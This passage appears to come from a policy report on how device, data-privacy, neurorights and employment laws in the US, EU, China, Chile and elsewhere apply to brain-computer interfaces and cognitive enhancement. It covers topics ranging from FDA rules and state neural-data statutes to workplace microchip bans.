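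The FDA proposed its ban again in March 2024. An official estimated that about 50 people had a treatment plan that included or might include the shocks (RAPS, *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*). The agency planned to issue a final rule in May 2026 (Disability Scoop, *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices*, 2026), but the month ended without a decision (JBizNews, *As FDA misses deadline on electric shock ban, disability advocates speak out*).

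The FDA can now ban a single use of a device, but the process is slow. Ten years after it first proposed banning a practice at one institution, the agency still had no ban in force. A much larger industry would probably oppose a ban on enhancement.

### Could the FDA use that power against enhancement?

The Center made its own shock devices, so the maker and the user had the same purpose. An implant company, by contrast, could market its product only for paralysis while surgeons implanted it in healthy clients without the company's encouragement. Under the amended law, a device loses its protected status "when intended for" a banned use. A court would have to decide whether a surgeon's intention is enough to remove that status or whether only the company's intention counts.

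To ban a use, the FDA would also have to find that it involves substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. An enhancement implant with little proven benefit might well meet that test today. But the FDA could not ban an implant on the grounds that it was unfair or put pressure on people who would rather do without one.

Congress could add such grounds or restrict the use directly. The D.C. Circuit majority cited human growth hormone as a product whose uses Congress had expressly limited. A similar law for brain implants would not require the FDA to prove a health risk.

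A willing surgeon would not be enough for most kinds of enhancement, because the software matters as much as the electrodes. A healthy client would want more than the cursor control that an implant for paralysis provides. If the company wrote new software for such clients, that would be strong evidence of a new intended use, which would need its own permission. Companies can agree a plan of future changes with the FDA and then make them without applying again, which suits AI decoders because they need regular updates. But the plan has to describe the changes in advance, so a plan to improve cursor control for paralysed patients would not cover a memory aid for healthy people.

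The FDA has less control over what the user connects to the implant. Someone who can move a cursor by thought can open any AI assistant on the computer without changing the implant or its decoder, though a healthy user could do the same with a keyboard.

### The wellness policy: headsets that nobody checks

Headsets that only record brain activity face far less scrutiny. Under its general wellness policy, the FDA does not intend to examine whether a product is a device, or whether it meets the rules if it is one, as long as the product is intended only for general wellness and poses little risk to its user or anyone else.

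The claims covered by the FDA's general wellness policy include improving concentration, problem-solving, multitasking and decision-making, and enhancing "learning capacity". That list includes much of what people mean by cognitive enhancement. A company can therefore advertise an EEG headset as an aid to concentration without first showing the FDA that it works. The FDA cautions that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

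The policy excludes products that are implanted or pierce the skin. It also excludes technology that may be unsafe without specific controls. The FDA's examples include a brain stimulator marketed to improve memory. A headset that measures attention can avoid review, but the whole product falls outside the policy if its maker adds electrical stimulation to raise attention.

The FDA issued the current version of its general wellness guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing one from 2019. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* calls the treatment of non-invasive body sensors the most significant change. Wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose can now qualify as general wellness products if they meet certain conditions. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) interprets this as a shift in what the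 agency considers low risk. The guidance still excludes implants. The new examples do not mention brain signals, but a headset that estimates stress from heart rate as well as EEG now has a clearer route to market.

A product outside the policy can still reach the market. Companies have sold weak electrical stimulators to consumers who want to think better. Wexler argued in *A Pragmatic Analysis of the Regulation of Consumer Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* that existing US law could cover these products comprehensively if agencies enforced it.

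Enforcing medical device law requires staff. In February 2025 Reuters reported that the US government had dismissed about 20 people from the FDA office responsible for neurological devices, including several who worked on Neuralink's applications. Within days, the agency asked some of them to return. A shortage of reviewers would tend to keep implants off the market longer, because a company cannot sell one until it is approved. Unapproved headsets would stay on sale longer, because they can be sold until an official has time to act.

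### The European Union: strict on stimulators, silent on recorders

The European Union's basic definition of a medical device requires a medical purpose. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this definition in a dispute between two makers of EEG equipment, Brain Products and BioSemi. It ruled that a system for recording brain activity is not a medical device unless its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

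The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, extended the rules to some products without a medical purpose. These are listed in its Annex XVI and include coloured contact lenses, skin fillers, and equipment that changes brain activity with electrical currents or with magnetic or electromagnetic fields that penetrate the skull. A stimulation headset sold to gamers therefore has to meet device rules even if its maker promises only faster reactions.

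In December 2022 the European Commission moved these non-medical stimulators into Class III, the highest risk class. It reasoned that changes to brain activity could last a long time and unintended effects might be hard to reverse. A certification organisation called a notified body must now examine the evidence before a company can sell such a product.

The maker also cannot justify side effects by citing the benefits of enhancement. An Annex XVI product must present no risk, or at most a risk consistent with a high level of protection for people's health. A company can weigh headaches from a stimulator against relief from depression, but not against better concentration, so it may face stricter rules when it sells the same hardware for enhancement. In the United States, by contrast, a company can avoid review of a low-risk product by dropping its medical claims.

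Annex XVI does not cover headsets that only record brain activity, because they send no current into the brain. Jotterand and colleagues write that non-invasive BCIs are the most widespread commercially and that companies increasingly market them to healthy people who want to concentrate better. General product safety rules apply to recording-only headsets, but no device regulator checks before sale whether they do what their makers claim.

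Oddly, EU device law covers a stimulation headband more clearly than an electrode in a healthy brain. The wording of Annex XVI suits a cap or magnetic coil outside the head, whose effects have to pass through the skull. It fits electrodes under the skull less well, and an implant that only records does not stimulate the brain at all. A company could argue that a recording implant for healthy people falls outside both Annex XVI and the definition of a medical device. A court might reject this, because that definition also mentions investigating or modifying processes in the body. National laws on surgery would apply in either case.

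In an advocacy paper, Jotterand and colleagues proposed that the EU distinguish explicitly between therapy and enhancement, and include BCIs in its planned Biotech Act. One of them directs the European Institute of Bioethics. The Commission has had other priorities, and in December 2025 it proposed revising the Medical Device Regulation, mainly to simplify the rules and reduce manufacturers' costs.

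Researchers who use brain stimulation warned in 2023 that the move to Class III would make research and treatment more expensive. Transitional rules let some older products stay on the market for several years, so it is too early to judge from sales whether the stricter classification keeps stimulators away from healthy buyers.

### China: medical clearance, with enhancement left open

In March 2026, China cleared for commercial use a brain implant called NEO, designed by Tsinghua University and the Shanghai company Neuracle Technology. It sits beneath the skull, on the membrane around the brain, and does not enter the brain tissue. The Debrief's *China Clears Brain-Computer Interfaces for Commercial Use* reported that the clearance covers certain patients with spinal cord injuries. Neuracle may sell the implant and hospitals may offer it to these patients as treatment, but the clearance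 does not extend to healthy people.

China's ethics guidelines for BCI research, issued by a national science ethics committee in February 2024, address enhancement more directly. They give priority to restoring lost functions, but also allow researchers to explore non-medical uses, such as regulating attention, sleep or memory, under strict regulation and where there is a clear benefit. How much enhancement research this permits depends largely on how ethics committees interpret "clear benefit". A small improvement in a laboratory memory test might satisfy one committee and not another.

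The guidelines apply to research, and a company that wanted to sell an enhancement implant would still need approval from the device regulator. Martin Schüttler, chief technology officer of the German implant company CorTec, told The Debrief that Chinese approval can be "substantially faster". He also expected young Chinese companies to have difficulty showing that their implants work well over the long term. CorTec competes with these companies, but his point about long-term evidence applies to every maker, because no company can shorten the years of follow-up it requires.

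### What device law blocks, delays and misses

The table shows how US and EU device law applies to healthy users.

| Product or use | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Implant sold for enhancement | Needs FDA approval | Unclear, especially if it only records |
| Medical implant that a doctor gives to a healthy person | Possible off-label; the FDA may ban the use | Depends largely on national medical law |
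| Stimulation headset sold to improve memory | Outside the wellness policy, though enforcement is limited | Highest risk class |
| Recording headset sold to improve concentration | Usually no FDA review | Outside device law without a medical purpose |
| General AI assistant with no sensor | Generally outside device law | Generally outside device law |

Device law is most effective against the open sale of enhancement implants in the United States. No company yet has the evidence it would need to market one there lawfully. In the EU, the equivalent barrier applies most clearly to stimulation headsets. China has approved an implant only for patients, though its guidelines leave room for research on enhancement.

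These barriers delay enhancement more than they prevent it, because they depend on risk. Surgeons learn from each medical trial how to place electrodes more safely and how long the electrodes last. A company can use that knowledge to argue for allowing implants in healthy people without having tested an enhancement on them. It would still have to show that the product works, but surgical danger would become a weaker objection every year. If the operation became as safe as other elective surgery, the FDA would have little reason to refuse an implant that worked.

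The agency would then judge the implant by its effects on the person who receives it. In the earlier example of the shared bonus pool, the first worker to adopt a device gains less than the others lose. A reviewer who considers only the user's health has no reason to count that loss.

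## Do neurorights and neural data laws limit enhancement?

While device law protects the user's health, a newer set of laws concerns what companies can learn from the user's brain. Some protect neural data, or recordings of activity in the nervous system. Others establish neurorights, which protect mental privacy, mental integrity and free choice from neurotechnology.

Campaigners for neurorights have mostly wanted to protect people who use neurotechnology, and some want more people to have access to it. The Neurorights Foundation, which the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste co-founded, has listed fair access to mental augmentation among five neurorights. Cognitive liberty, the claimed right to decide whether and how to alter one's own mind, includes the right to choose enhancement as well as to refuse it. A court that recognised such a right could strike down a ban on enhancing consenting adults.

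### Chile: a constitutional amendment and a headset

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. When Congress approved the amendment in 2021, Senator Guido Girardi, one of its main promoters, said it would protect the psyche, "the last frontier" of the human being (Taipei Times, 2021). The amendment became law on 14 October 2021, according to *About the constitutional protection of neurorights* (2022).

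Under the amendment, science and technology must serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. Congress must set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using technology on people, and must give special protection to brain activity and the information it yields. Congress could use these rules to restrict enhancement, but the amendment itself does not forbid any particular use.

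Girardi brought the first major case himself. He had bought a wireless EEG headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv. Muñoz explains in *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026) that Girardi chose a free licence, which gave him no access to his own recordings. Emotiv kept users' data in its cloud even after they deleted their accounts, and its privacy policy let it share Girardi's data with third parties for purposes he had never specifically approved. Muñoz is not a neutral observer, since he contributed to a brief supporting Girardi.

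Emotiv answered that Girardi had accepted its terms and that it used anonymised data for research. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that research on people's brain data needs their specific consent, which Girardi had not given by accepting those terms. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about his use of the headset. It also told the health and customs authorities to check that the device's sale, use and data handling complied with the law.

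The court did not ban the headset, so a healthy Chilean could still use one to improve concentration, provided its maker followed the rules. Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties, so Emotiv's other customers could not simply rely on the order to have their own recordings deleted.

Senators introduced a separate bill in 2020 that was supposed to set more detailed rules. The original version would have applied Chile's organ donation law to neural data. Chileans may not sell their organs, so companies could not have paid people for brain recordings. Ruiz, Ramos-Vergara and colleagues (2021), in *Efectos negativos en la investigación y el quehacer médico en Chile*, warned that the bill could damage research and medical care, and urged legislators to learn from the mistakes of an earlier law on patients' rights.

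The bill was still pending when *Neuroderechos en Chile*, by Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, examined it alongside the 2023 ruling. Congress passed a general data protection law in 2024, but it does not settle which neurotechnologies people may use. Without the bill, a company cannot tell from the constitution which kinds of enhancement Chile would allow, and judges must decide case by case.

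### What US states count as neural data

Most US states that regulate neural data have done so by adding it to existing privacy laws. Pluribus News counted five state laws by July 2026, and Delaware added a sixth in September. The laws differ mainly in how they define neural data, whether they cover inferences from other information, and what consent they require.

| State and start date | What the law covers | Inferences from other data | Consent |
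|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, August 2024 | Activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves, if used to identify someone | Not mentioned in the definition | Opt-in |
| California, January 2025 | Activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Excluded | No general opt-in; users can limit some uses |
| Montana, October 2025 | Activity of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation | Express consent for collection, research, marketing and disclosure |
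| Vermont, May 2026 | No definition | Not mentioned | No rule |
| Connecticut, July 2026 | Activity of the brain and spinal cord only | Not expressly excluded | Tests of consent and necessity; consent for sale or targeted advertising |
| Delaware, January 2027 | Neural data, as a type of sensitive data | Included if they reveal a sensitive category | Opt-in, and the use must be necessary and proportionate |

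*The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four state neural data laws and finds that each one's definition of neural data risks covering too much or too little. Nerves control the hands, so a broad definition might cover movements of a computer mouse. Colorado avoids this by covering neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. But companies do not currently use neural data that way, so the law may apply to very few products.

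California's stricter rules apply only when a company uses neural data to infer something about the person, so a headset that only turns brain signals into cursor movements might escape them. Montana has the most extensive consent rules of the first four states, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). However, Montana's legislators added them to a genetic privacy law without changing its definition of the companies it covers. Victory pointed out that the definition mentions only companies that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data. A headset company that does neither could argue that the rules don't apply to it.

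Suppose three products estimate when someone is losing concentration. An EEG headband reads brain activity, a pair of glasses measures pupil size, and an AI assistant detects when its user types more slowly. Connecticut's definition of neural data covers the headband but probably not the glasses or the assistant. Montana's expressly leaves out pupil dilation and movement, and California's leaves out anything inferred from non-neural information. A company could therefore learn much the same things about a person's mind with fewer restrictions by using a different sensor or no sensor at all.

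Delaware comes closest to closing that gap. Its law treats inferences as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026). If the assistant inferred depression from someone's typing, the inference would probably count as sensitive, because the law already protects health information. It is less clear whether an estimate of concentration would count, since it reveals neither a diagnosis nor a recording of the nervous system.

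Delaware also limits sales of sensitive data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, a company may sell such data only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product or service the customer requested. It must also give clear notice, obtain consent and keep a record of that consent for five years. The law applies to companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 Delaware consumers, or 5,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling personal data, so a small start-up might not be covered.

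### Vermont's rights and the proposed federal study

Vermont considered regulating what a BCI does to its user as well as what it records. Its bill at first would have prohibited using a BCI to bypass a person's conscious decision-making without specific, written informed consent, according to Morrison & Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026). The early version would also have let individuals sue, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

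Legislators left those provisions out of the version that the governor signed on 18 May. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) recognises six rights, including freedom of thought and protection from "unauthorized neurotechnological alterations in mental functions critical to personality". It contains no definitions and sets no penalties for violating these rights. An advisory council must recommend definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027. The word "unauthorized" suggests that people may authorise changes to their own minds.

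Congress has not passed a comparable federal law, although members have introduced bills on neural data (Revision Legal, *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*, 2026). In September 2025 Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study how companies use neural data and related signals, such as eye movements and heart rate, and to recommend rules. The act would not itself limit enhancement.

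Federal privacy rules for medical providers cover some neural recordings made in healthcare, but not most of those from consumer headsets. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Antonopoulos pointed out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the agency must judge case by case whether a practice is unfair or deceptive, and cannot regulate medical devices directly.

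### How data rules can slow or redirect a product

A BCI's decoder learns from its user's brain recordings, but to work well from the first day, it must also learn patterns common to many people, so the company needs their recordings too. Customers will usually let the company use their recordings to train their own decoder, because the product might not work otherwise. They have less reason to let the company keep those recordings to develop other products.

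Suppose a company has 10,000 customers who each record 50 hours a year, or 500,000 hours altogether. If it may train on the recordings unless a customer objects, and one in ten objects, it can use 450,000 hours. If customers must opt in and only one in five agrees, it can use 100,000. Under the opt-in rule, the company would need four and a half years to collect what it could otherwise collect in one. The percentages are invented, but they show how a consent rule could delay a product that needs a lot of data.

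The company might shorten the delay by paying volunteers, collecting recordings abroad, or designing a decoder that learns from fewer examples. It might also process signals on the headset so fewer recordings reach its servers. These responses would change where the product comes from and how it works, but people could still buy it.

Withdrawing consent may have little effect on a decoder already trained on the person's data. An Illinois bill that Cooley described would require a company to delete a person's neural data within 30 days of that person withdrawing consent, and to tell anyone it had given the data to that they must delete it too. But deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Connecticut's amended law also covers AI training, according to PYMNTS's *Connecticut’s Expanded Data Privacy Law Covers AI Training* (2026), but its disclosure rule concerns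 large language models, which do not include decoders of hand movements.

None of the six state laws forbids an adult to consent to enhancement. KFF Health News quoted Sean Pauzauskie, medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, as saying that the spirit of the laws in Colorado, California and Montana was to protect the neural data itself, not to regulate any algorithm that might use it. Montana's law mentions "mental augmentation" in its definition of neurotechnology, but only to specify which devices and data it covers.

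Better privacy could even make enhancement more attractive. In the earlier example of a hundred workers sharing a bonus pool, the device cost each user 4, including discomfort and risk. Suppose 1 of that 4 came from worry about what the company would do with the recordings, and a strict data law removed the worry. The first adopter would then gain 6.8 instead of 5.8. If everyone adopted the device, each worker would end up with 7 instead of 6, still less than the original 10.

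### What UNESCO and the OECD recommend

In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, the first global standard on the subject. It advises against non-therapeutic use on children and young people because their brains are still developing. For adults who use neurotechnology outside medicine, it emphasises informed consent, clear information and closer regulation of products that could influence behaviour or cause addiction. It raises ethical concerns about enhancement, including unequal access, but does not call for a general ban.

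The advice on children goes further towards prevention than any of the US state laws. A government that followed it would stop schools from trying out attention headbands on healthy pupils, as some schools in China have done. A UNESCO recommendation asks governments to apply its principles through legislation or other measures, and they must report what they have done. But it is not a treaty, and no court can penalise a country that ignores it. The United States, where Neuralink and several other leading BCI companies are based, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

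The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on governing neural data in October 2026. As LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, reported, it included a study of 16 neurotechnology companies in six countries. They generally sorted their information into four groups:

- physiological data, such as brain signals
- non-physiological data
- inferred data, such as an AI model's conclusions about someone's emotions
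- ancillary data, such as technical information about the device

Most of the companies were unsure how the law classified neural data, or how rules on medical devices, AI and privacy fitted together. The OECD recommended clearer classification and responsibilities, common standards, secure ways to share data, and closer international cooperation. Its analysts favoured rules that depend on the purpose and risk of each application. These recommendations do not bind governments either.

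Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, pointed out that the companies reported dealing with medical device regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. Sixteen companies are too few to represent the industry, and a company can obey a privacy law without speaking to the authority that enforces it. Still, data rules are unlikely to shape products much if product designers rarely think about those authorities. Britain's data protection regulator plans to consult on neural data guidance in early 2027.

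### Do neurorights duplicate existing rights?

Critics of neurorights argue that human rights law already protects the mind. The right to privacy applies to personal information however someone obtains it, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has included freedom of thought since 1948. A special right for each technology might even suggest that the older rights do not apply to it. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, the debate seems to be ending, and several influential bodies see no evident need for new rights. The Neurorights Foundation has removed its own call for new human rights from its website.

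Girardi's case gives the critics some support, because a court could object to Emotiv's terms under ordinary data protection principles whether the data came from his brain or from a fitness tracker.

Supporters reply that neurotechnology poses new problems for the older rules. People can choose what they write down, but not which brain signals a headset picks up. Andrew (2025) argued in *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance* that this makes meaningful consent harder, and that existing legal frameworks may need to develop to protect mental privacy. The European Institute of Bioethics wants the EU to reconsider the scope of its fundamental rights to include neurorights and "identity integrity". A specific right may also prompt officials to act. Chile's court ordered an inspection of a headset that would probably have reached American customers without any regulator's review.

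The case for legal protections beyond privacy is stronger for devices that stimulate the brain. A headset could change its user's mood without storing any recordings, so a privacy law would have little to regulate. A right to mental integrity would apply more directly, but mainly to changes the user had not agreed to, so it would do little to stop someone who wanted their mood changed.

### Should rules follow the source of data or its use?

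Although Muñoz supported Girardi in court, he argues that laws should regulate neural data based on how people use it, not where it came from. He is partly concerned that a rule covering every brain recording can obstruct basic research by scientists who have no interest in profiling anyone. Solove (2026) reached a related conclusion about consumers in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, arguing that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient because companies can infer so much about mental activity from other data.

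A rule against using signs of fatigue to time advertisements would apply equally to all three products that estimate concentration (the headband, the glasses and the assistant). It would still let a sleep laboratory study fatigue. A rule based on the source of the data might restrict the laboratory but fail to cover the assistant.

But regulators may find it harder to check how a company uses data than whether it collects it, because they can see a headset's electrodes but not the conclusions the company draws from recordings on its servers. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, gave KFF Health News another reason to control collection when she asked what companies might be able to read from today's data in five years. A law that lists harmful uses cannot include those nobody has thought of yet. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026) reported that the UN has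 already warned of one unexpected use, in which recordings from gaming headsets could become evidence in court.

Legislators can combine approaches. Genser recommends protecting both neural data and the inferences that companies draw from it, and Delaware's law takes a step in that direction. California has also begun to regulate neural data collection in the workplace, according to Morrison & Foerster's *California Breaks New Ground in Regulating Neural Data Collection*. For regulating enhancement, rules on use are more promising than rules on data, because they could cover an AI assistant that has no sensor.

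### Do data rules miss the wider system?

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, takes the criticism further. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the group's statement of 8 September 2026, argues that governments should look beyond data to "neuro-AI infrastructures". These are the devices, AI models, cloud services, business practices and institutions that together collect brain data and turn it into products. They might infer a person's mental state, adapt to it, and influence what the person thinks or does next.

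Consent to neural recordings does not limit the power a company can gain by training a decoder on them. A company could obtain proper consent from a million headset users, train a decoder on their recordings, and then delete the recordings. It would have followed the data rules but would still own a model that can interpret the brain signals of people who never contributed to it. If most headsets came to depend on that model, the company could raise its prices, change how the AI responds, or withdraw the service, and users who had built their work around it would have little choice but to accept.

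The Group accepted that many of the capabilities it discussed are unevenly developed, and said that governance should be proportionate to both present capabilities and plausible future ones. This matters because broad rules written for imagined systems could burden medical devices that patients need now. An "infrastructure" is also difficult to regulate. A data protection authority can order a company to delete a file, as Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to do, but no single authority oversees a system that includes the headset, the cloud service and the AI model.

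## Can the law protect people who refuse?

Rules that depend on consent assume that people can say no without losing much. That depends on who is asking. A police officer may order a suspect to wear an EEG headset. An employer may require one for a job, or a school may require one for admission. Or an employer may leave the choice to its staff but promote those who work faster because they wear one.

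Consent rules work best against orders, since a person who obeys an order has not consented. They are harder to apply when a worker signs a consent form to keep a job, because a court must then decide whether that agreement counts. European data protection authorities generally assume that it doesn't, because employees depend on their employer.

A consent rule offers no remedy to a worker who declines an optional device and falls behind a colleague who wears one, because the colleague validly consented and nobody has done anything to the worker. Gioino (2026), in *Washington state wants to keep employers from microchipping workers*, quoted the privacy scholar Michael Zimmer on how staff might see the offer of such a device: "yes, it's voluntary, but is my job in jeopardy if I don't?"

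### Compulsory brain tests in criminal justice

Police in India have used a brain-wave test on suspects since the 2000s, according to the trade news site Inside BCI (2026). The suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime, while software looks for signs that they experienced the events described. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing someone to take a related test violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. Suspects may still take a test if they agree to it before a magistrate, and some ask for one to clear their names.

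UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a broader ban in a report to the General Assembly dated 27 August 2026 (A/81/351). He asked governments to prohibit all compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in the justice system, including lie detection, software that claims to read thoughts or memories, and neuromodulation, which alters the activity of the nervous system. Under such a ban, a court could not order a prisoner to accept brain stimulation intended to reduce aggression.

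Guterres was also wary of apparent consent. He recommended that people who agree have an independent lawyer and be able to withdraw, and that courts examine their consent especially strictly, because custody puts people under pressure. He also recommended that independent scientists test the technology before a court accepts its results. Global Issues reported that Claudia Fuentes Julio, a senior UN human rights official, presented the report to the General Assembly on 15 October. The report's recommendations do not bind governments.

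Even under a strict ban on compulsion, a suspect who declines the test may look guilty if innocent suspects regularly ask for it. Courts can partly address this by forbidding anyone to treat the refusal as evidence, as US criminal courts already do when a defendant chooses not to testify. An employer can't be neutral in the same way if the worker who refused a device also produces less.

### EEG headsets at work and in school

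Employers and schools have used EEG headsets mainly to monitor people, not to enhance them. According to Nexithon Technologies, the report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations named no employer or school that uses BCIs for enhancement, but organisations are trying them out to monitor fatigue in aviation and mining. The Australian SmartCap, made for miners and lorry drivers, has electrodes in a band that fits inside a cap or helmet. It estimates how well the wearer can resist sleep and warns them when they are at risk.

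Other employers have tried to measure emotions. In 2018 the South China Morning Post reported that production workers at Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric wore caps with sensors that measured their brain activity. Software looked for signs of depression, anxiety or anger, and managers used the results to adjust the pace of work. A researcher on a similar project, who had an interest in its success, told the newspaper that workers had resisted at first because they thought the caps could read their minds, but later got used to them. The caps probably did not measure emotion reliably, since movement easily disturbs EEG recordings.

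In 2019, a pupil at one of the Chinese schools that tried BrainCo's attention headbands told the Wall Street Journal that his parents punished him for low scores. Later that year, a primary school in Jinhua stopped using the headbands after criticism on social media. Pupils at a school that drew less attention might have had to keep wearing them.

### California's ban on collecting workers' neural data

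California has gone further than requiring workers' consent. Assembly Bill 1883 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI-enabled surveillance tools to collect employees' neural data or infer their emotional state. The law covers public and private employers, so it would protect teachers in a state school but not pupils.

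The ban makes no exception for workers who agree, and the law defines a surveillance tool as almost any device that collects data about employees. A factory that gives a willing technician a headset to steer a robotic arm might therefore break the law, because the headset's AI has to read neural data to work. A court could decide that a device which only carries out its wearer's commands is not a surveillance tool. Otherwise, a law against surveillance would also prevent employers from supplying most BCIs for enhancement.

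The exception for aerospace and defence covers the development of aircraft and of products for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only where an employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract. A missile manufacturer could not monitor its engineers' brains without such a need.

The safety exception is less clear. The law does not prohibit an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the banned tools. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) takes this to mean that a safety tool is lawful only if it does not collect neural data or infer emotions with AI. The trade publication HR Dive describes the exception without that condition. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that an earlier version allowed safety tools only if their AI did not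 make certain inferences, such as about emotions. An employer could argue that legislators dropped the condition on purpose. Under HR Dive's reading, a Californian mine could require its drivers to wear EEG helmets that detect fatigue, but under Barnes & Thornburg's, it could not use them even with volunteers.

An employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation. If a headset made a worker $5,000 a year more productive, a single penalty would not deter the employer. But if each of 250 working days counted as a violation, the total could reach $125,000. Barnes & Thornburg notes that the cost depends on whether officials count violations by employee, use or incident. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will do most of the enforcement, because state Senate amendments removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill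 Tracker*.

The law also does not address the hardest kind of pressure. If a worker buys a headset and uses it without sending the employer any data, the employer may reward the extra output because it collects no data. The law probably would not cover a device that stimulates the brain without recording from it either.

### Two decades of laws against implanted microchips

US states have regulated implants at work for longer, although these are identity chips the size of a grain of rice, usually placed in the hand. Wisconsin passed the first law against compulsory chips in 2006. Gioino lists 13 states that had such laws before Washington joined them in March 2026. LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026) counts "at least 11", so the total including Washington is between 12 and 14, depending on which laws are counted.

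These laws generally leave people free to volunteer. In 2017 the Wisconsin company Three Square Market offered its staff chips that could open doors and pay at vending machines, and 41 of its 85 employees accepted. Nevada's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *NRS 200.870*, expressly lets people choose an implant, although Carnegie Council's *The Rise of Preemptive Bans on Human Microchip Implants* (2024) describes the state as also banning voluntary programmes. Forcing an implant on an employee is a felony in Nevada and Alabama.

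States have had almost no occasion to enforce their bans on compulsory chips. The Carnegie Council knew of no case in which a US employer had forced workers to have a chip, and neither it nor LexisNexis mentions a prosecution or lawsuit under any of these laws. A lawyer quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, called Indiana's law "a pre-emptive strike" meant to warn employers against even considering compulsory chips. Employers' lack of interest explains the absence of cases at least as well as deterrence does, since 37 states had no such law in 2024 and nobody had recorded compulsory chips there either.

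Legislating early made the laws easy to pass. Washington's Senate approved its bill unanimously and the House by 87 votes to 6, and nobody opposed it in committee hearings. No company had money invested in compulsory chips, and no worker depended on one. By contrast, the first users of a device in the earlier example of the shared bonus pool gain from it, so they have a reason to fight a ban.

The drawback is that legislators have to guess what future devices will look like. Alabama's law covers chips that use radio frequency identification, so it might not cover a brain implant that communicates by Bluetooth. Washington's covers devices under the skin that hold an identification number or personal information that an external scanner can retrieve, and a court might or might not decide that a brain implant qualifies. Indiana's definition is much broader. Counsel Stack's *Indiana § 22-5-8-1*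 (2026) gives it as "any acoustic, optical, mechanical, electronic, medical, or molecular device", which would include a brain implant. None of the three laws applies to a headset, because a headset stays outside the body.

### A worker passed over for promotion

Indiana's law is also the closest existing model for a right to refuse enhancement. According to FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 22. Labor and Safety § 22-5-8-2* (2024), an employer may not require an implant as a condition of employment, of a particular position, or of extra pay or benefits. The employer also may not discriminate in pay or working conditions against an employee for refusing one.

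Suppose two claims handlers at an insurance company in Indianapolis want the same promotion. One has a brain implant and settles 12 claims a day. The other declined an implant, settles 10, and does not get the promotion. Whether the law helps the second handler depends on why the company chose the first.

| Reason for the decision | Does Indiana's law help? |
|---|---|
| The new position requires an implant | Yes |
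| The company gives credit for having an implant | Yes |
| The manager resented the refusal | Yes, if the worker can prove it |
| The colleague settled more claims | Probably not |

In the last case, the company can say that it would have promoted anyone who settled 12 claims a day, with or without an implant. The worker missed the promotion because they refused the implant, but the company did not penalise them for refusing.

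Disability law offers little more protection. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with an impairment that substantially limits them compared with most of the population. If most people had implants, people without them might well be limited by comparison. But they would not qualify on that basis alone, because the Act also requires an impairment, and a healthy brain without an implant is not impaired.

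The act would help people in some situations. Employers may require medical examinations of current staff only when these are job-related and necessary for the business, which might rule out some compulsory headsets. A worker could ask for an exemption if a medical condition makes an implant dangerous or, under a separate law, if they have a religious objection. *Stop Before It Starts*, a law article on employee microchips, argues that employers must respect such rights to accommodation. But employers generally don't have to lower their production standards for a disabled employee, so an exempt worker could still lose a promotion to someone faster.

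Sex discrimination law might reach further, because a rule that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it excludes far more women than men. Suppose 25% of a company's men and 15% of its women had a brain chip, matching the shares who said in the YouGov survey that they would consider one. If the company promoted only people with chips, women would qualify at 60% of the men's rate. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978, anything below 80% suggests discrimination. The company would then have to show that the chip was job-related and necessary for the business. It would fail if the chip did little, but could succeed if the chip made people much better at the job.

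RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations saw the same gap. Nexithon Technologies reports that they asked governments to decide early how discrimination law should treat augmented and unaugmented people who work side by side. But making "unenhanced" a protected characteristic would not by itself help the claims handler, because the company could still cite the number of claims.

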